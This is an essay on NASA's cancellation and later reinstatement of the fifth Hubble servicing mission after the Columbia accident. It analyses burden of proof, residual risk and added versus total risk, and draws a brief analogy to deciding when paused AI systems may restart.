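# Restarting after an accident: the cancelled and reinstated Hubble repair mission as a model for pausing and resuming AI systems

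## The Columbia accident and the Hubble mission that was cancelled, then flown

The Hubble Space Telescope has orbited the Earth since April 1990, and shuttle astronauts visited it five times to repair and upgrade it. In January 2004, a year after the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way home and all seven of its crew died, the head of NASA cancelled the fifth visit on safety grounds. A new head reinstated it in October 2006, and the shuttle Atlantis flew it in May 2009. The telescope's orbit stayed the same throughout and the list of repairs changed only a little, but the shuttle, the evidence about it and the person in charge had all changed. The two decisions are therefore a useful case for anyone who has to judge when a hazardous activity may restart after an accident.

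### The loss of Columbia

At launch, a shuttle consisted of the winged orbiter that carried the crew, two solid-fuel boosters, and a large external tank coated in insulating foam. Columbia lifted off on 16 January 2003. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), a large piece of foam came off the tank 81.7 seconds after liftoff, near where the orbiter was attached. The shuttle was then at about 65,600 feet and moving at almost two and a half times the speed of sound. A fifth of a second later, the foam struck the front edge of the left wing near carbon panel 8, one of the panels that protected that edge from heat.

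Nobody noticed the strike until the next day, when ground teams reviewed the launch film. Some engineers tried without success to get pictures of the wing in orbit. The mission ran for 16 days and met all its objectives. On 1 February, as Columbia re-entered the atmosphere, air that was probably hotter than 5,000 degrees Fahrenheit entered the hole and melted the wing's aluminium structure from inside. The first abnormal reading came 270 seconds into re-entry, but the orbiter stored the data on board without transmitting it, so neither the crew nor Mission Control knew. The control system kept Columbia on its planned course until the damaged wing could no longer withstand the thicker air over Texas. Columbia broke up 16 minutes before it was due to land.

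NASA set up the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB) within two hours of losing the shuttle's signal, under a procedure it had adopted after the Challenger accident of 1986. Harold Gehman, a retired admiral, chaired the board, which had 13 members and a staff of more than 120 and worked for nearly seven months. The board described itself as independent, and its conclusions were very critical of NASA, although some 400 NASA engineers assisted it.

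The board found a physical cause, the hole that the foam made in the wing, and an organisational cause rooted in NASA's history and habits. Managers had relied on past success instead of testing, and had explained away the danger of earlier foam strikes. Barriers inside the agency kept safety information from the people who needed it and stifled professional disagreement, and an informal chain of command had developed outside its rules.

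The Columbia Accident Investigation Board made 29 recommendations and marked 15 of them as conditions for the next launch. The programme of repairs, tests and reviews that followed was known as return to flight. The 15 conditions dealt largely with the physical cause of the accident: NASA had to stop the foam from coming off, film launches better, and find ways to inspect and repair the heat shield in orbit. Most of the organisational changes were among the other 14 recommendations, which the board thought necessary for flying safely over the longer term. The board held that management practices were as much a cause of the accident as the foam, and wrote that without organisational change it had "no confidence" in other corrective actions. Yet NASA could meet the conditions for its next launch with much of the organisational work still to do.

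### What Hubble needed

Before the accident, NASA had planned to send a shuttle to Hubble in early 2005. The telescope normally needed three of its six gyroscopes, which sense its rotation and help keep it pointed at a target. By January 2004 only four still worked. Its six batteries, which power it on the night side of each orbit, had been in use since 1990. When NASA cancelled the mission, engineers gave the telescope an even chance of lasting until mid-2007, the journalist William Harwood reported in *NASA cancels final Hubble telescope servicing mission* (2004).

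The National Research Council's *Assessment of Options for Extending the Life of the Hubble Space Telescope* (2005) explained that with one working gyroscope or none, Hubble could do no science but could remain safe until a repair mission arrived. If the batteries ran too low, however, the structure around the optics would get cold enough to suffer damage that no later mission could repair. The planned mission would replace the gyroscopes and batteries, along with one of the sensors used to point the telescope precisely. It would also install two new instruments, the Wide Field Camera 3 and the Cosmic Origins Spectrograph, which were already nearly complete.

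Only astronauts had ever done this kind of work on Hubble. NASA had designed the telescope for astronauts to service, with handrails and parts that a gloved hand could exchange, and it expected a shuttle to visit every three to six years. By 2002, crews had visited four times. They met the objectives of every visit and also made repairs that nobody had foreseen.

The fifth visit to Hubble was called Servicing Mission 4, or SM4, because NASA had split the third mission in two. Hubble's gyroscopes were failing quickly in 1999, and NASA wanted to replace them before the rest of the third mission's equipment was due to fly. NASA's *Hubble Space Telescope* (2023) dates Servicing Mission 3A to December 1999 and Servicing Mission 3B to March 2002. SM4 was also numbered STS-125 in the shuttle programme's own series.

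### Why a shuttle at Hubble could not reach the space station

After Columbia, NASA wanted crews to have a safe haven, a place where the crew of a damaged shuttle could wait for repair or rescue. The International Space Station could serve as one for most flights. The National Research Council cited a NASA analysis in which the station could house a stranded crew for 30 to 90 days beyond the planned mission. A crew at Hubble would have only its own shuttle and could last 17 to 30 days with almost everything switched off.

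Such a crew could not simply fly over to the station. Hubble circles at an altitude of about 350 miles and the station, in those years, at about 220, but the difference in height is the lesser problem. The two orbits lie in different planes, at least 23.1 degrees apart. A spacecraft in a circular orbit that wants to turn its path through an angle θ, without changing its speed, needs a change of velocity of

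Δv = 2v sin(θ/2),

where v is its orbital speed. At Hubble's height v is about 7,600 metres per second, so a turn of 23.1 degrees takes roughly 3,000 metres per second. Bill Cooke (2004), in *Why doesn't NASA attach the Hubble Space Telescope*, gave the same figure from NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, and added that a shuttle in orbit could change its velocity by about 700. It carried less than a quarter of what the trip required.

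### From cancellation to launch

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 February 2003 | Columbia breaks up over Texas. NASA suspends shuttle flights. |
| August 2003 | The CAIB publishes its report, with 29 recommendations. |
| 16 January 2004 | NASA's administrator, Sean O'Keefe, cancels SM4. NASA goes on to study a robotic mission in its place. |
| 5 March 2004 | Gehman writes to Senator Barbara Mikulski that the CAIB's members are split on the merits of the flight. |
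| December 2004 | The National Research Council recommends a shuttle mission and advises against robotic repair. |
| April 2005 | Michael Griffin takes over as administrator. |
| 31 October 2006 | Griffin reinstates SM4, with a launch planned for May 2008. |
| 27 September 2008 | A data unit on Hubble fails, and NASA postpones a launch planned for 14 October. |
| 11 May 2009 | Atlantis launches. It lands on 24 May. |

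O'Keefe cancelled the mission because its crew would have had neither a safe haven nor a proven way to repair the heat shield. The CAIB had not told NASA to cancel it. NASA (2009) mistakenly wrote in its press kit for the flight that the board had recommended that all future shuttles fly in orbits from which they could reach the station. For flights that did not go to the station, the board had asked for a way to inspect and repair the heat shield without the station's help. The cancellation was NASA's own judgement about whether it could or should meet that requirement for a single flight.

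Astronomers and the public objected strongly. Mikulski, whose state of Maryland is home to the NASA centre that runs Hubble, asked O'Keefe to get an independent opinion on whether the board's recommendations required him to cancel the mission. O'Keefe asked Gehman, who called for a "deep and rich study" of what the country would gain and risk by flying it. The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, took on that study.

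By then NASA was working on the robotic alternative, which would have put no crew in danger. The National Research Council thought it very unlikely to work. The robot would have had to approach and grip Hubble in a manoeuvre that no spacecraft had ever performed autonomously, and NASA had allowed 39 months to develop it. On a realistic schedule it would have launched in early 2010, about 29 months after the council expected the gyroscopes to fail. The council put the chance of failing to secure three more years of science at about 80 percent for the robot and 30 percent for a shuttle crew. These estimates covered the risk to the telescope, so they could not settle whether astronauts should go, but they did rule out the robot as a way to avoid that decision. NASA later dropped robotic repair as too risky and too expensive (Harwood, 2005, *A servicing mission's ambitious goals*).

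Griffin favoured a shuttle mission from the start of his term, but he reinstated it only after three flights had tested the changes made since Columbia. He could still do so because work on the mission had never stopped. Preston Burch, who managed the Hubble programme, said at the press conference that day that Congress and NASA's administrator had asked his team to carry on with the new instruments and spare parts (SpaceRef, *NASA Press Conference*, 2006). In practice SM4 had been closer to suspended than cancelled. If NASA had disbanded the team in 2004, a change of mind two years later might have come too late.

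The telescope also lasted longer than the engineers had feared. They wrote software that let it observe with two gyroscopes, and found ways of recharging the old batteries that slowed their decline. But one instrument stopped working in August 2004 and another in January 2007, so the crew that flew had more to repair than the crew of 2005 would have had. One repair required removing more than a hundred tiny screws while wearing pressurised gloves.

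When Atlantis launched, a second shuttle, Endeavour, stood ready on the neighbouring pad to rescue the crew, but it was not needed. The astronauts replaced the batteries and gyroscopes, installed both new instruments and got the two broken ones working again. One of the spacewalkers was John Grunsfeld, an astronomer who had been NASA's chief scientist in January 2004. Harwood quotes Grunsfeld as saying on the day of the cancellation that "they made the right decision." By October 2006, according to Spaceflight Now, he was telling reporters that a mission to Hubble was worth risking one's life for. The two statements can both be sincere, because flying the shuttle in 2006 was a different risk from flying it in 2004.

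### Residual risk, risk acceptance and the go/no-go decision

Three terms from safety engineering help analyse the two decisions. Suppose a head teacher must decide, at seven on a winter morning, whether to send a coach of pupils over a mountain pass. The coach has winter tyres, a crew has gritted the road, and the driver knows the route, but there is still some chance of a crash. This is the *residual risk*, the risk that remains after all planned safety measures are in place. If the head knows the risk, has the authority to decide, and sends the coach anyway, that is *risk acceptance*. The head's yes or no is the *go/no-go decision*, a formal choice by a named person, at a set time, on whether to proceed with a hazardous operation.

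A mechanic can report that the tyres are sound, but the head must still decide whether to travel and cannot present the mechanic's report as that decision. The Return to Flight Task Group, which reviewed how NASA was carrying out the board's conditions, likewise separated its review from the decision to fly. It wrote that the administrator and his staff would determine whether the remaining risk was low enough for the shuttle to fly again, and that the group itself would make no finding on whether the next flight was safe.

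Small pieces of orbiting debris can destroy a shuttle, and NASA's rules required the agency's leaders to make the decision when the risk of catastrophic impact was greater than 1 in 200. Harwood (2009) reported in *STS-400* that a preliminary estimate for SM4 was 1 in 185, which was above that threshold. New radar data and a better model of Atlantis's orientation in orbit lowered the estimate to 1 in 229, so the rule no longer required the leaders to decide. However, the full range of estimates ran from 1 in 167 to 1 in 302, which included the threshold. John Shannon, who managed the shuttle programme, called the threshold "fairly arbitrary" and said its purpose was to make sure the discussion took place at the right level. That seems a reasonable defence, because such a threshold makes somebody in particular responsible for the residual risk, even though it cannot show that a flight is safe.

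AI now poses much the same problem. Several times during 2026, companies and governments halted advanced AI systems and later restarted them. A pause may apply to a system's training, its use inside the company that built it, or its public release, and each can restart separately. In 2004, NASA had an accident report, a list of conditions for the next launch, and an administrator responsible for the decision, but there is no settled procedure yet for deciding when restarting an AI system is justified.

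## The 2004 decision not to fly: who has to prove what

O'Keefe's case for cancelling SM4 rested on the *burden of proof*, the rule that decides which side loses when the evidence is inconclusive. In a safety decision, either the people who want to go ahead have to prove that the operation is safe, or the people who want to stop have to prove that it is unsafe.

Who has the burden of proof matters mainly when the risk is poorly understood. Suppose an agency will accept a chance of disaster up to some limit t, and its engineers can say only that the true chance lies between a low figure a and a high figure b. An agency that demands proof of safety flies only if b is below t. An agency that demands proof of danger flies unless a is above t. If t lies between a and b, the first agency stays on the ground and the second flies, on the same evidence. The 2009 debris estimate for SM4 was similar,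 with a range that included NASA's threshold. The side with the burden of proof must also find the money and time for the tests.

### Columbia and the worried engineers

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that, during Columbia's last flight, NASA's managers required engineers worried about the foam strike to prove that it endangered the shuttle, when the engineers should have had to show only that nobody could yet call it safe. They had little chance of proving the danger. In *Gehman*, Gehman told Harwood (2005) that the team assessing the strike had "crummy photographs" of the launch and could not tell from them whether the damage was a hazard. Pictures taken in orbit might have settled the matter, but the engineers had failed to get any. Not knowing the state of the wing therefore counted in favour of carrying on, although it was itself a reason for concern.

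The shuttle's designers had begun with the opposite rule, that the external tank must shed no debris at all. On Columbia's first flight, in 1981, debris did so much damage that NASA had to replace more than 300 tiles. Engineers said afterwards that they would have struggled to clear the shuttle for launch if they had known to expect so much debris. But Columbia landed safely, as did later shuttles with similar damage, and NASA came to treat the damage as a maintenance job. In October 2002, foam from the same part of the tank hit a booster on an Atlantis flight without doing serious harm, and NASA went on flying.

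In a speech to the American Astronomical Society on 1 June 2004, O'Keefe said the board wanted NASA to commit itself to "prove that it is safe", and that for a flight to Hubble "we're nowhere near close to proving that it's safe." Pastorek (2005) quotes the speech in *The Hubble Servicing Mission Controversy*, the fullest defence of the cancellation. Paul Pastorek was NASA's general counsel until June 2004 and took part in the decision.

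Pastorek supports this principle with findings about how managers handled one foam strike, none of which is among the board's 29 recommendations. The principle is still reasonable, but nobody could prove a shuttle flight safe in the ordinary sense of the word. NASA had lost two shuttles in 113 flights. Pastorek guessed that a shuttle with every recommended repair might be about 99 percent reliable, which would mean losing one crew in every hundred flights. "Safe" therefore needed a definition, and O'Keefe took it to mean compliance with the board's report.

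### O'Keefe's argument

The main official statement of the argument is NASA's *Cancellation of the Fifth Hubble Servicing Mission* (2004), a white paper that the agency released in March of that year. Put together with Pastorek's article and O'Keefe's speech, it runs as follows:

1. NASA must comply fully with the CAIB's recommendations.
2. For flights that do not go to the space station, the board recommended a way to inspect and repair the heat shield without the station's help.
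3. NASA itself also requires a safe haven and a rescue shuttle for every crew.
4. NASA cannot have all this ready for a Hubble flight before the telescope fails, probably in 2007 or 2008.
5. NASA should therefore cancel the flight now, and not go on preparing for it in the hope that the work will be finished in time.

### A promise to comply with an unread report

NASA adopted the first premise the day before the board published its report. According to Pastorek, the agency's leaders met to decide on their public response without having seen the report. Somebody proposed that they accept all the findings and comply with all the recommendations. Others objected that this was reckless, since the board might demand something about debris that no engineer could achieve, and the shuttle would never fly again. The leaders made the promise anyway, with no thought of Hubble. They reasoned that NASA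 had asked for an independent investigation, and that it would not really be accepting one if it picked and chose among the results.

A promise like this matters only if it is kept when that is inconvenient, and by Pastorek's account NASA had a history of ignoring safety advice, following it in part or forgetting it. William Readdy, who headed NASA's human spaceflight office, told Steven Dick, then NASA's chief historian, that flying to Hubble without meeting the recommendations would be "conclusive proof" that the agency had learned nothing from Columbia. Dick interviewed the main participants, and his account of the decision is an appendix to Launius and DeVorkin (2014), *Hubble's Legacy*.

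But a promise to comply leaves open what compliance requires, and NASA and the board's chairman disagreed about that in Hubble's case.

### What the board meant by recommendation 6.4-1

For flights to the station, the board's Recommendation 6.4-1 called for a "practicable" capability to inspect the heat shield and make emergency repairs to the widest possible range of damage, with the station's help. For all other flights, it called for a "comprehensive autonomous (independent of Station) inspection and repair capability", also for the widest possible range of damage. The board wanted every crew to inspect the shield early in its flight, and eventually wanted every shuttle to be able to inspect and repair its shield without the station, in case it failed to reach the station or dock, or was damaged after leaving.

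In the winter of 2003 NASA could not inspect and repair a shuttle away from the space station. It was developing a long boom with a camera on the end to examine the edges of the wings, but it planned to have the station's crew photograph the tiles on the shuttle's underside, and it had no equivalent for a flight to Hubble. It also planned to use the station's robotic arm to hold spacewalking astronauts steady while they made repairs, and it thought a substitute might take "months or years" to develop. It had made very little progress on materials for repairing holes of any size. NASA concluded in the white paper that it could comply with the board's report or fly the mission, "but not both".

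Gehman read the recommendation differently. In a letter to Mikulski on 5 March 2004, he wrote that the board had deliberately asked for something "less technically challenging" on flights that did not go to the station, in other words, "Do the best you can." That lower standard is hard to find in the text, where "practicable" applies only to station flights and "comprehensive" only to the others. In December 2003 O'Keefe had only the report to go on, and a reader in that position would probably have concluded that the standard for Hubble was the stricter one. He could have asked Gehman what the board meant, but did so only in late January, after announcing the cancellation.

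However, Gehman also wrote in the letter that the board had known it was reducing its requirements, and that reducing them increases the risk: "It cannot be seen any other way." He called the difference in risk "probably small, but it is not zero", and doubted that anyone could know it in advance. The passages Mikulski quoted when she made the letter public included a more general warning that shuttle flights are dangerous and NASA should fly as few as it could.

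Pastorek found "Do the best you can" a "fairly remarkable" translation, and asked why the board had not written those words. He inferred that its members had Hubble in mind, realised that a flight there would be less safe, and kept the requirement loose so as not to rule out the flight. He read the admission of higher risk as a warning from Gehman to Mikulski. The National Research Council interpreted the phrase more mildly, as meaning that NASA should make its best effort while considering how much safety each effort would add.

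Pastorek's complaint about the drafting is fair. Readers should be able to tell from the text what a condition for restarting a dangerous activity requires. But if he is right that the board deliberately left room for a flight to Hubble, then NASA could have flown there and complied with the report, and the white paper's "but not both" is wrong. The remaining reason not to fly is a judgement that the extra risk was not worth taking. O'Keefe was entitled to make that judgement, but he could not base it on the board's authority.

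Gehman went further a year later. He told Harwood that the board had worded the repair recommendation "as broadly and as loosely as we possibly could" to avoid constraining itself or NASA. The board wanted NASA to work on four defences: preventing debris, seeing it when it came off, inspecting the shuttle in orbit, and repairing it. Strength in some could make up for weakness in others, provided NASA kept working on all four. NASA was by then preparing to launch its first station flight without a certified repair method, and Gehman thought this acceptable. So NASA was not applying the strict reading it had used for Hubble even to its station flights, though a crew at the station would have had somewhere to wait.

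### The requirements that NASA added

The safe haven was NASA's own idea. NASA acknowledged in the white paper that the safe haven "goes beyond compliance" with the board's recommendations, and the National Research Council confirmed that the board had not recommended one. The board had considered rescue only in hindsight, finding that if managers had established before the seventh day that Columbia's wing was badly damaged, a hurried launch of Atlantis might have reached the crew before their supplies ran out.

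For a Hubble flight, NASA would have needed a second shuttle on the neighbouring launch pad, with its countdown starting before the first shuttle had left. NASA would have had no time to change the rescue shuttle's cargo or to correct whatever had crippled the first one. The stranded crew would have had to cross in spacesuits from one shuttle to the other while the two flew in formation at 17,500 miles per hour, which nobody had tried before. NASA expected to have to waive many of its own safety rules in the rush.

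These were serious objections, and an agency may reasonably add protections that its investigators did not ask for. But the Hubble mission was now failing to meet a requirement that NASA had set itself and could relax. In the white paper, NASA promised a rescue capability for every flight. By the time the National Research Council reported, at the end of 2004, NASA required the station safe haven for only the first two flights and planned to consider whether to extend the requirement. The council also doubted that preparing two shuttles at once would be the "unprecedented" workload NASA described, because the ground teams regularly worked on three at a time. The teams did prepare two shuttles at once in 2009.

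### Whether there was time

The white paper's timetable began with a flight to the station in March 2005, followed by eight more to complete the station's American core. NASA could then send a shuttle to Hubble in the spring of 2007 at the earliest, partly because it had to launch in daylight so that cameras could see any debris. It expected Hubble's batteries to last into 2007 or 2008. The gyroscopes were harder to predict, but according to GAO's *Space Shuttle* (2004), a report by Congress's audit office, NASA expected fewer than three to be working by the middle of 2006 and fewer than two a year later. The timetable left no room for delay, yet within about a year of the board's report, NASA had already moved its first launch from early 2004 to the summer, then the autumn, then the following spring.

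However, part of the timetable reflected NASA's priorities. NASA had promised its foreign partners that it would finish the space station, so the station came before Hubble. The telescope's end date was also less certain than it seemed. *Hubble Sacrificed in Wake of President Bush's New Space Vision* (Physics Today, 2004) reported that Ed Weiler, who headed NASA's science office, hoped to have a way of observing with two gyroscopes by 2005, which might keep Hubble working until 2008.

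O'Keefe's most persuasive reason for not waiting to decide was that continued preparation would create pressure to fly. If NASA kept preparing, he told the astronomers in June, it would probably have to choose between flying without having met the recommendations and letting Hubble fail with a trained crew standing by. Everyone would spend the months before launch expecting a "go". The board had found this kind of pressure before Columbia, when a deadline for building the space station may have begun to influence managers' decisions, including their response to the foam strike of October 2002. Pastorek counts the fear of a repeat among the most important reasons for the cancellation. Because O'Keefe decided three years early, nobody would have to make the go/no-go decision under that pressure.

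But cancelling a flight is a bigger step than declining to fly yet. Under a rule of "prove it is safe", missing proof is reason enough to keep a shuttle on the ground today. Cancelling also assumes that the proof will still be missing in 2007, and that forecast needs its own evidence. When Dick asked whether the decision had been intuitive, O'Keefe answered "Absolutely, no question", and explained that nobody could demonstrate by analysis whether NASA would meet the recommendations in time. O'Keefe had made a judgment based on the trend over several months of meetings.

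Grunsfeld, the chief scientist, looked for a probabilistic risk assessment of the flight, a computer model that estimates how likely a vehicle's many possible failures are to destroy it, but none existed. NASA's general model of the shuttle was under review and left out the danger of foam from the tank. Bryan O'Connor, NASA's head of safety, told Dick that nobody should make such a decision from a model alone, because it would miss things like the distraction of preparing an unusual flight while the shuttle was only just returning to service. He was right, but the board had criticised Columbia's managers for going straight to the conclusion with "little discussion of analysis, assumptions, issues, or ramifications". NASA grounded the flight on a forecast that it had not held to the standard of analysis it demanded from people who wanted to fly.

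Senator Mikulski agreed with O'Keefe that safety came first, according to Capital News Service's *NASA Agrees That In-Depth Look at Future of Hubble Telescope Is Merited* (2004). But in her office's *Gehman's initial review of Hubble mission released* (2004), she objected that cancelling the last repair was like major surgery, where a patient told that an irreversible operation is necessary gets a second opinion. On this view, anyone who wants to rule out an option permanently must also justify doing so. Losing a telescope is far less serious than losing a crew, so the burden of proof should be lighter, but it is hard to see why there should be none.

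### Evidence that nobody was producing

A rule that demands proof of safety works only if somebody is assigned to look for it. After January 2004, nobody at NASA really had that job for a shuttle flight to Hubble. Work continued on the telescope's new parts, but the missing evidence was about the shuttle. In July, the National Research Council urged NASA not to rule out a shuttle mission. A NASA official told GAO that the agency was neither ruling one out nor actively pursuing one. In November, there was still no design for inspecting and repairing a shuttle without the space station, or for rescuing its crew.

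NASA had not estimated the cost of the repair mission when it cancelled the flight, and did so only when GAO asked. Its estimate was $1.7 billion to $2.4 billion, including roughly $260 million to $300 million for independent inspection and repair and about $300 million for a rescue capability, but it could not document the main figures. An official explained that NASA could not do a risk analysis without a design. NASA had no design because it had cancelled the mission, and it had cancelled the mission because it could not show that the risk was acceptable.

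O'Keefe would have answered that the alternative was to spend a great deal of money maintaining what he called a "fiction". Steve Isakowitz, NASA's comptroller, similarly told Dick that the agency might not have known until the last minute whether it could fly, and would have had to pay for everything in the meantime. But NASA could have paid for the inspection and repair designs and put off the rest. Some of the evidence came as a by-product of work for the space station. Once the station had grown past a certain point, a docked shuttle's arm would no longer be able to move the shuttle into position for repairs, so NASA had to find another way to get an astronaut to the damage. The National Research Council noted that the same method would work at Hubble. If the station had not needed it, the reasons for cancelling might have remained true only because nobody was working to change them.

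### How NASA recorded the decision

Dick had to reconstruct the decision largely from interviews, which suggest that it was made gradually. On 7 November 2003, Weiler showed O'Keefe a range of possible launch dates and recommended one more mission. Weiler left believing that NASA was "on the road to an SM4". Over the Thanksgiving weekend, O'Keefe and Isakowitz finished the 2005 budget request and tentatively left the mission out. Isakowitz remembered it as one of "a million other decisions". On 2 December he presented the budget to the heads of NASA's offices, and Weiler learned that the mission had been left out. O'Keefe thought the final decision "probably converged" about then, and he told President Bush about it on 19 December. Grunsfeld learned of it on 7 January, at a meeting he had expected to be about the launch date.

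He then had to plan the announcement, set for 28 January. A White House official let the news slip to congressional staff on the 14th, a newspaper printed it the next day, and O'Keefe hurried to tell the Hubble team on the 16th. NASA issued no press release. Within days there was confusion about who had supported the decision. One scientist wrote in a memo, which appears in SpaceRef's *Hubble Servicing Mission SM4 Cancelled by NASA Headquarters (Internal Memos)*, that the science office opposed it. Anne Kinney, who ran the office's astronomy division, replied that the office had not opposed it and fully supported it. Yet Beckwith, the director of the institute that operates Hubble, reported that Kinney and Weiler had been careful to say they had not recommended cancelling. All of these accounts can be true, but with a short written record, nobody would have had to guess.

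O'Keefe first set out detailed reasons on paper in a letter to Mikulski on 26 January, ten days after the announcement. He emphasised risk, arguing that the problems posed by the new tools and procedures were "surmountable" one by one but too dangerous together. The white paper followed on 11 March, more than three months after the mission had dropped out of the budget. In the meantime, The Space Review's *Space shuttle safety and the Hubble servicing mission* had to piece together NASA's reasoning from officials' remarks and letters to newspapers. The speech about proving safety came in June. These reasons are compatible, and O'Keefe may have held all of them from the start, but we cannot tell from documents written after the decision which of them led to it.

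The Space Review's *Hubble slips away*, reporting on a talk that Dick gave in early 2005, described the cancellation more as one result of a series of events than as a conscious decision. Pastorek remembers it as a close decision that O'Keefe made on principle. The two accounts are closer than they seem, because O'Keefe's worries about the recommendations had been growing since September and the budget deadline forced him to decide.

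### Money and the Moon

Many people suspected at the time that safety was a pretext. Physics Today reported that O'Keefe cited "safety and budget concerns", and the announcement came two days after Bush unveiled a new policy to send astronauts back to the Moon and on to Mars.

The evidence for a budget motive is weak. Isakowitz insisted that NASA would have found the money, and Weiler's office had identified funds to cover the delay. GAO also found that nobody had estimated the mission's cost, so O'Keefe is unlikely to have based his decision on it. The budget did determine when O'Keefe had to decide, because he had to either include money for the mission or leave it out, and he felt that including it would signal a plan to fly.

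The new space policy is harder to separate from the decision. O'Keefe and Readdy both denied any link, and Dick found no sign that Hubble had come up in the White House's deliberations. O'Keefe and Readdy were defending a decision they were involved in, but the dates support them, because the mission was missing from the budget six weeks before Bush's speech. However, a White House group had been discussing the shuttle's retirement since the summer, and O'Keefe told Bush about Hubble during a briefing on the new policy. PBS's *NASA Ends Service Missions to Hubble Telescope* (2004) reported Grunsfeld's explanation that there was no time for the mission before the shuttle retired. The retirement date also had a large effect on the later cost estimate, which included between $400 million and $1.1 billion for keeping the shuttle in service three months longer.

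The policy probably did not cause the cancellation, but it made the decision easier to defend and harder to undo. It reserved the shuttle for finishing the station and set 2010 as the likely end of its service. That date was partly about safety, because the board had said that NASA would have to recertify the whole shuttle to fly it after 2010. NASA wrote in the white paper that the best way to reduce the risk was to fly less, but it was still planning another 25 to 30 flights to the station, each with most of the launch and re-entry dangers of the one Hubble flight it had cancelled.

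## Added risk compared with total risk

The planned station flights gave O'Keefe's critics a good argument. If NASA was willing to send crews to the station 25 or 30 times, its reason for refusing to send one to Hubble had to be something different about Hubble. This argument concerns *added risk*, the difference in risk between an operation and some alternative, whereas a demand to "prove that it is safe" concerns *total risk*, the operation's overall chance of causing a serious loss.

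Total risk and added risk can give opposite answers. Suppose an agency will accept no more than a 1 percent chance of losing a crew, and its engineers put the chance at 1.5 percent for a station flight and 1.6 percent for a Hubble flight. Neither flight meets that limit. But if the agency makes station flights routinely and judges the Hubble flight by its added risk, it can approve that flight too, because it is only 0.1 percentage points riskier. A comparison can also make a low risk look high. A new lift that kills someone once in ten million journeys is very safe, even if it is ten times as dangerous as the old one, which did so once in a hundred million.

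Added risk also depends on the alternative. The Hubble flight adds very little risk compared with a station flight, but it adds its full risk compared with keeping the seven astronauts at home. For the crew, the second comparison was the relevant one, because nobody was proposing to send them to the station instead.

### How the committee worked

The National Research Council committee on Hubble's future, chaired by the space scientist Louis Lanzerotti, based its safety case on the first comparison. Its task was to assess the scientific value of keeping Hubble going, the safety of a shuttle flight, the feasibility of a robotic one, and the balance of risk and benefit for any option it found acceptable. According to Pastorek, the members included a former NASA administrator, two Nobel laureates, a robotics expert, a former astronaut and a former member of the Columbia Accident Investigation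 Board (CAIB).

O'Keefe gave the committee three reasons for treating Hubble differently from the station: the added risk to the crew, the added time and money, and the discipline of fully meeting every requirement. The third reason is about keeping a promise, so comparing Hubble and station flights could not refute it.

NASA still had no figures comparing the risk of a shuttle flight to Hubble with that of a flight to the space station. It did not expect to finish updating its risk model until late 2004, about when the National Research Council's committee was due to report. NASA staff gave engineering judgements instead, and in most cases said only that a feature of the Hubble flight was "higher risk" or "lower risk" than its equivalent at the station. The council wrote that the committee would have preferred to review a full risk assessment but had to make its own qualitative one.

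To compare the two flights, the committee needed only the difference between their risks, which can be easier to estimate than either total. Let c be the risk that both flights share, and let h and s be the risks specific to the Hubble and station flights. When all three are small, the total risks are roughly c + h and c + s, so the difference is roughly h − s and doesn't depend on c. NASA staff told some of the members that launch and landing accounted for the vast majority of the danger and were comparable on the two flights, so the committee could ignore the largest unknown. It still needed h and s, but had only NASA's labels for them.

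The committee considered the shared risk high. In its table of possible failures on a shuttle mission to Hubble, it put the loss of the shuttle or crew during launch in the highest band of likelihood, at least 1 in 100 missions. It could therefore regard a Hubble flight as very dangerous but hardly more dangerous than the alternative.

### What the committee found

The National Research Council compared the two flights on each protection NASA wanted after Columbia and on the danger from orbiting debris.

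| | Flight to the station | Flight to Hubble |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Camera boom on the shuttle's arm, plus photographs by the station's crew | Arm and boom alone, which takes longer |
| Repair | Beside the station at first; after about the eighth flight, an astronaut works from the boom | An astronaut works from the boom |
| Safe haven | 30 to 90 days on the station | 17 to 30 days in a powered-down shuttle |
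| Rescue | Second shuttle in normal preparation | Second shuttle waiting on the launch pad |
| Orbiting debris | Less debris, more exposed position | More debris, more sheltered position |

The committee concluded that a Hubble flight could meet all the requirements, though the repair method was still in development. It also thought the station's safe haven was weaker than the number of days it could last suggests. Ten people would have to live on supplies NASA had sent up beforehand, with a life-support system that any single failure could disable. At Hubble, extra tanks could keep a powered-down shuttle going for up to 15 more days, but NASA would need almost three years to get them ready. Moving a stranded crew to the rescue shuttle would take three spacewalks, two of them with a robotic arm holding the shuttles together. The committee called the transfer complex but well within NASA's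 experience.

The Hubble flight had the lower debris risk at the time, although NASA was working on changes that it expected to reverse the order. The committee expected the eventual difference to be too small to matter.

The committee listed several ways of flying that it would accept after a proper analysis of the crew's safety, including one with inspection and repair but no rescue shuttle.

It concluded that the difference in the risk of losing the shuttle and crew was "extremely small". Inspection, repair and rescue help a crew only if something has damaged the shuttle, and NASA would not fly again until it had certified a tank that no longer shed dangerous pieces of foam. If damage was rare, a lower chance of surviving it would add little risk.

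An invented example shows how much depends on that condition. Suppose 1 percent of flights end in a disaster that no repair or rescue could prevent, and let d be the chance of crippling damage that the crew discovers in time. Suppose also that repair or rescue saves the crew in 80 percent of these cases at the station and 50 percent at Hubble. The risk of losing the crew on a flight is then 1 percent plus d times the chance that repair and rescue fail.

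| Chance of damage, d (invented) | Station flight | Hubble flight | Added risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | 1.10% | 1.25% | 0.15 points |
| 1 in 50 | 1.40% | 2.00% | 0.60 points |

The chances of rescue are the same in both rows, but the added risk is four times as large in the second because damage is four times as common. The committee's finding therefore depended on the new tank's reliability, and no shuttle had yet flown with it.

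The committee weighed this risk against what the flight would achieve. It put the chance of failure at about 30 percent with a crew and 80 percent with the robot, so sending a crew raised the chance of a successful repair by about 50 percentage points. The committee drew partly on a study by the Aerospace Corporation, which estimated that the robotic mission would most likely take 65 months to develop, 26 more than NASA had allowed, and would have about a 50 percent chance of failure. The committee's own estimate for the robot was higher partly because Hubble's electronics were ageing. Astronauts could reduce the risk of those failures by replacing old parts, but the robot could not.

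The committee judged the mission "worth the risk", but it had not examined the risk of the station flights, which it used as its standard. It assumed that those flights would go ahead and accepted NASA's implied view that they were worth the danger to their crews, without judging this for itself. In its summary, it called the risk of a station flight "already accepted by NASA and the nation". NASA had accepted that risk without an up-to-date estimate of it, and it is unclear when the nation accepted it.

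### Pastorek's objections

Pastorek thought the committee had held the station to a stricter standard than Hubble. For example, the committee worried that the station's life support might break down, although a crew stranded at Hubble would have only their damaged shuttle.

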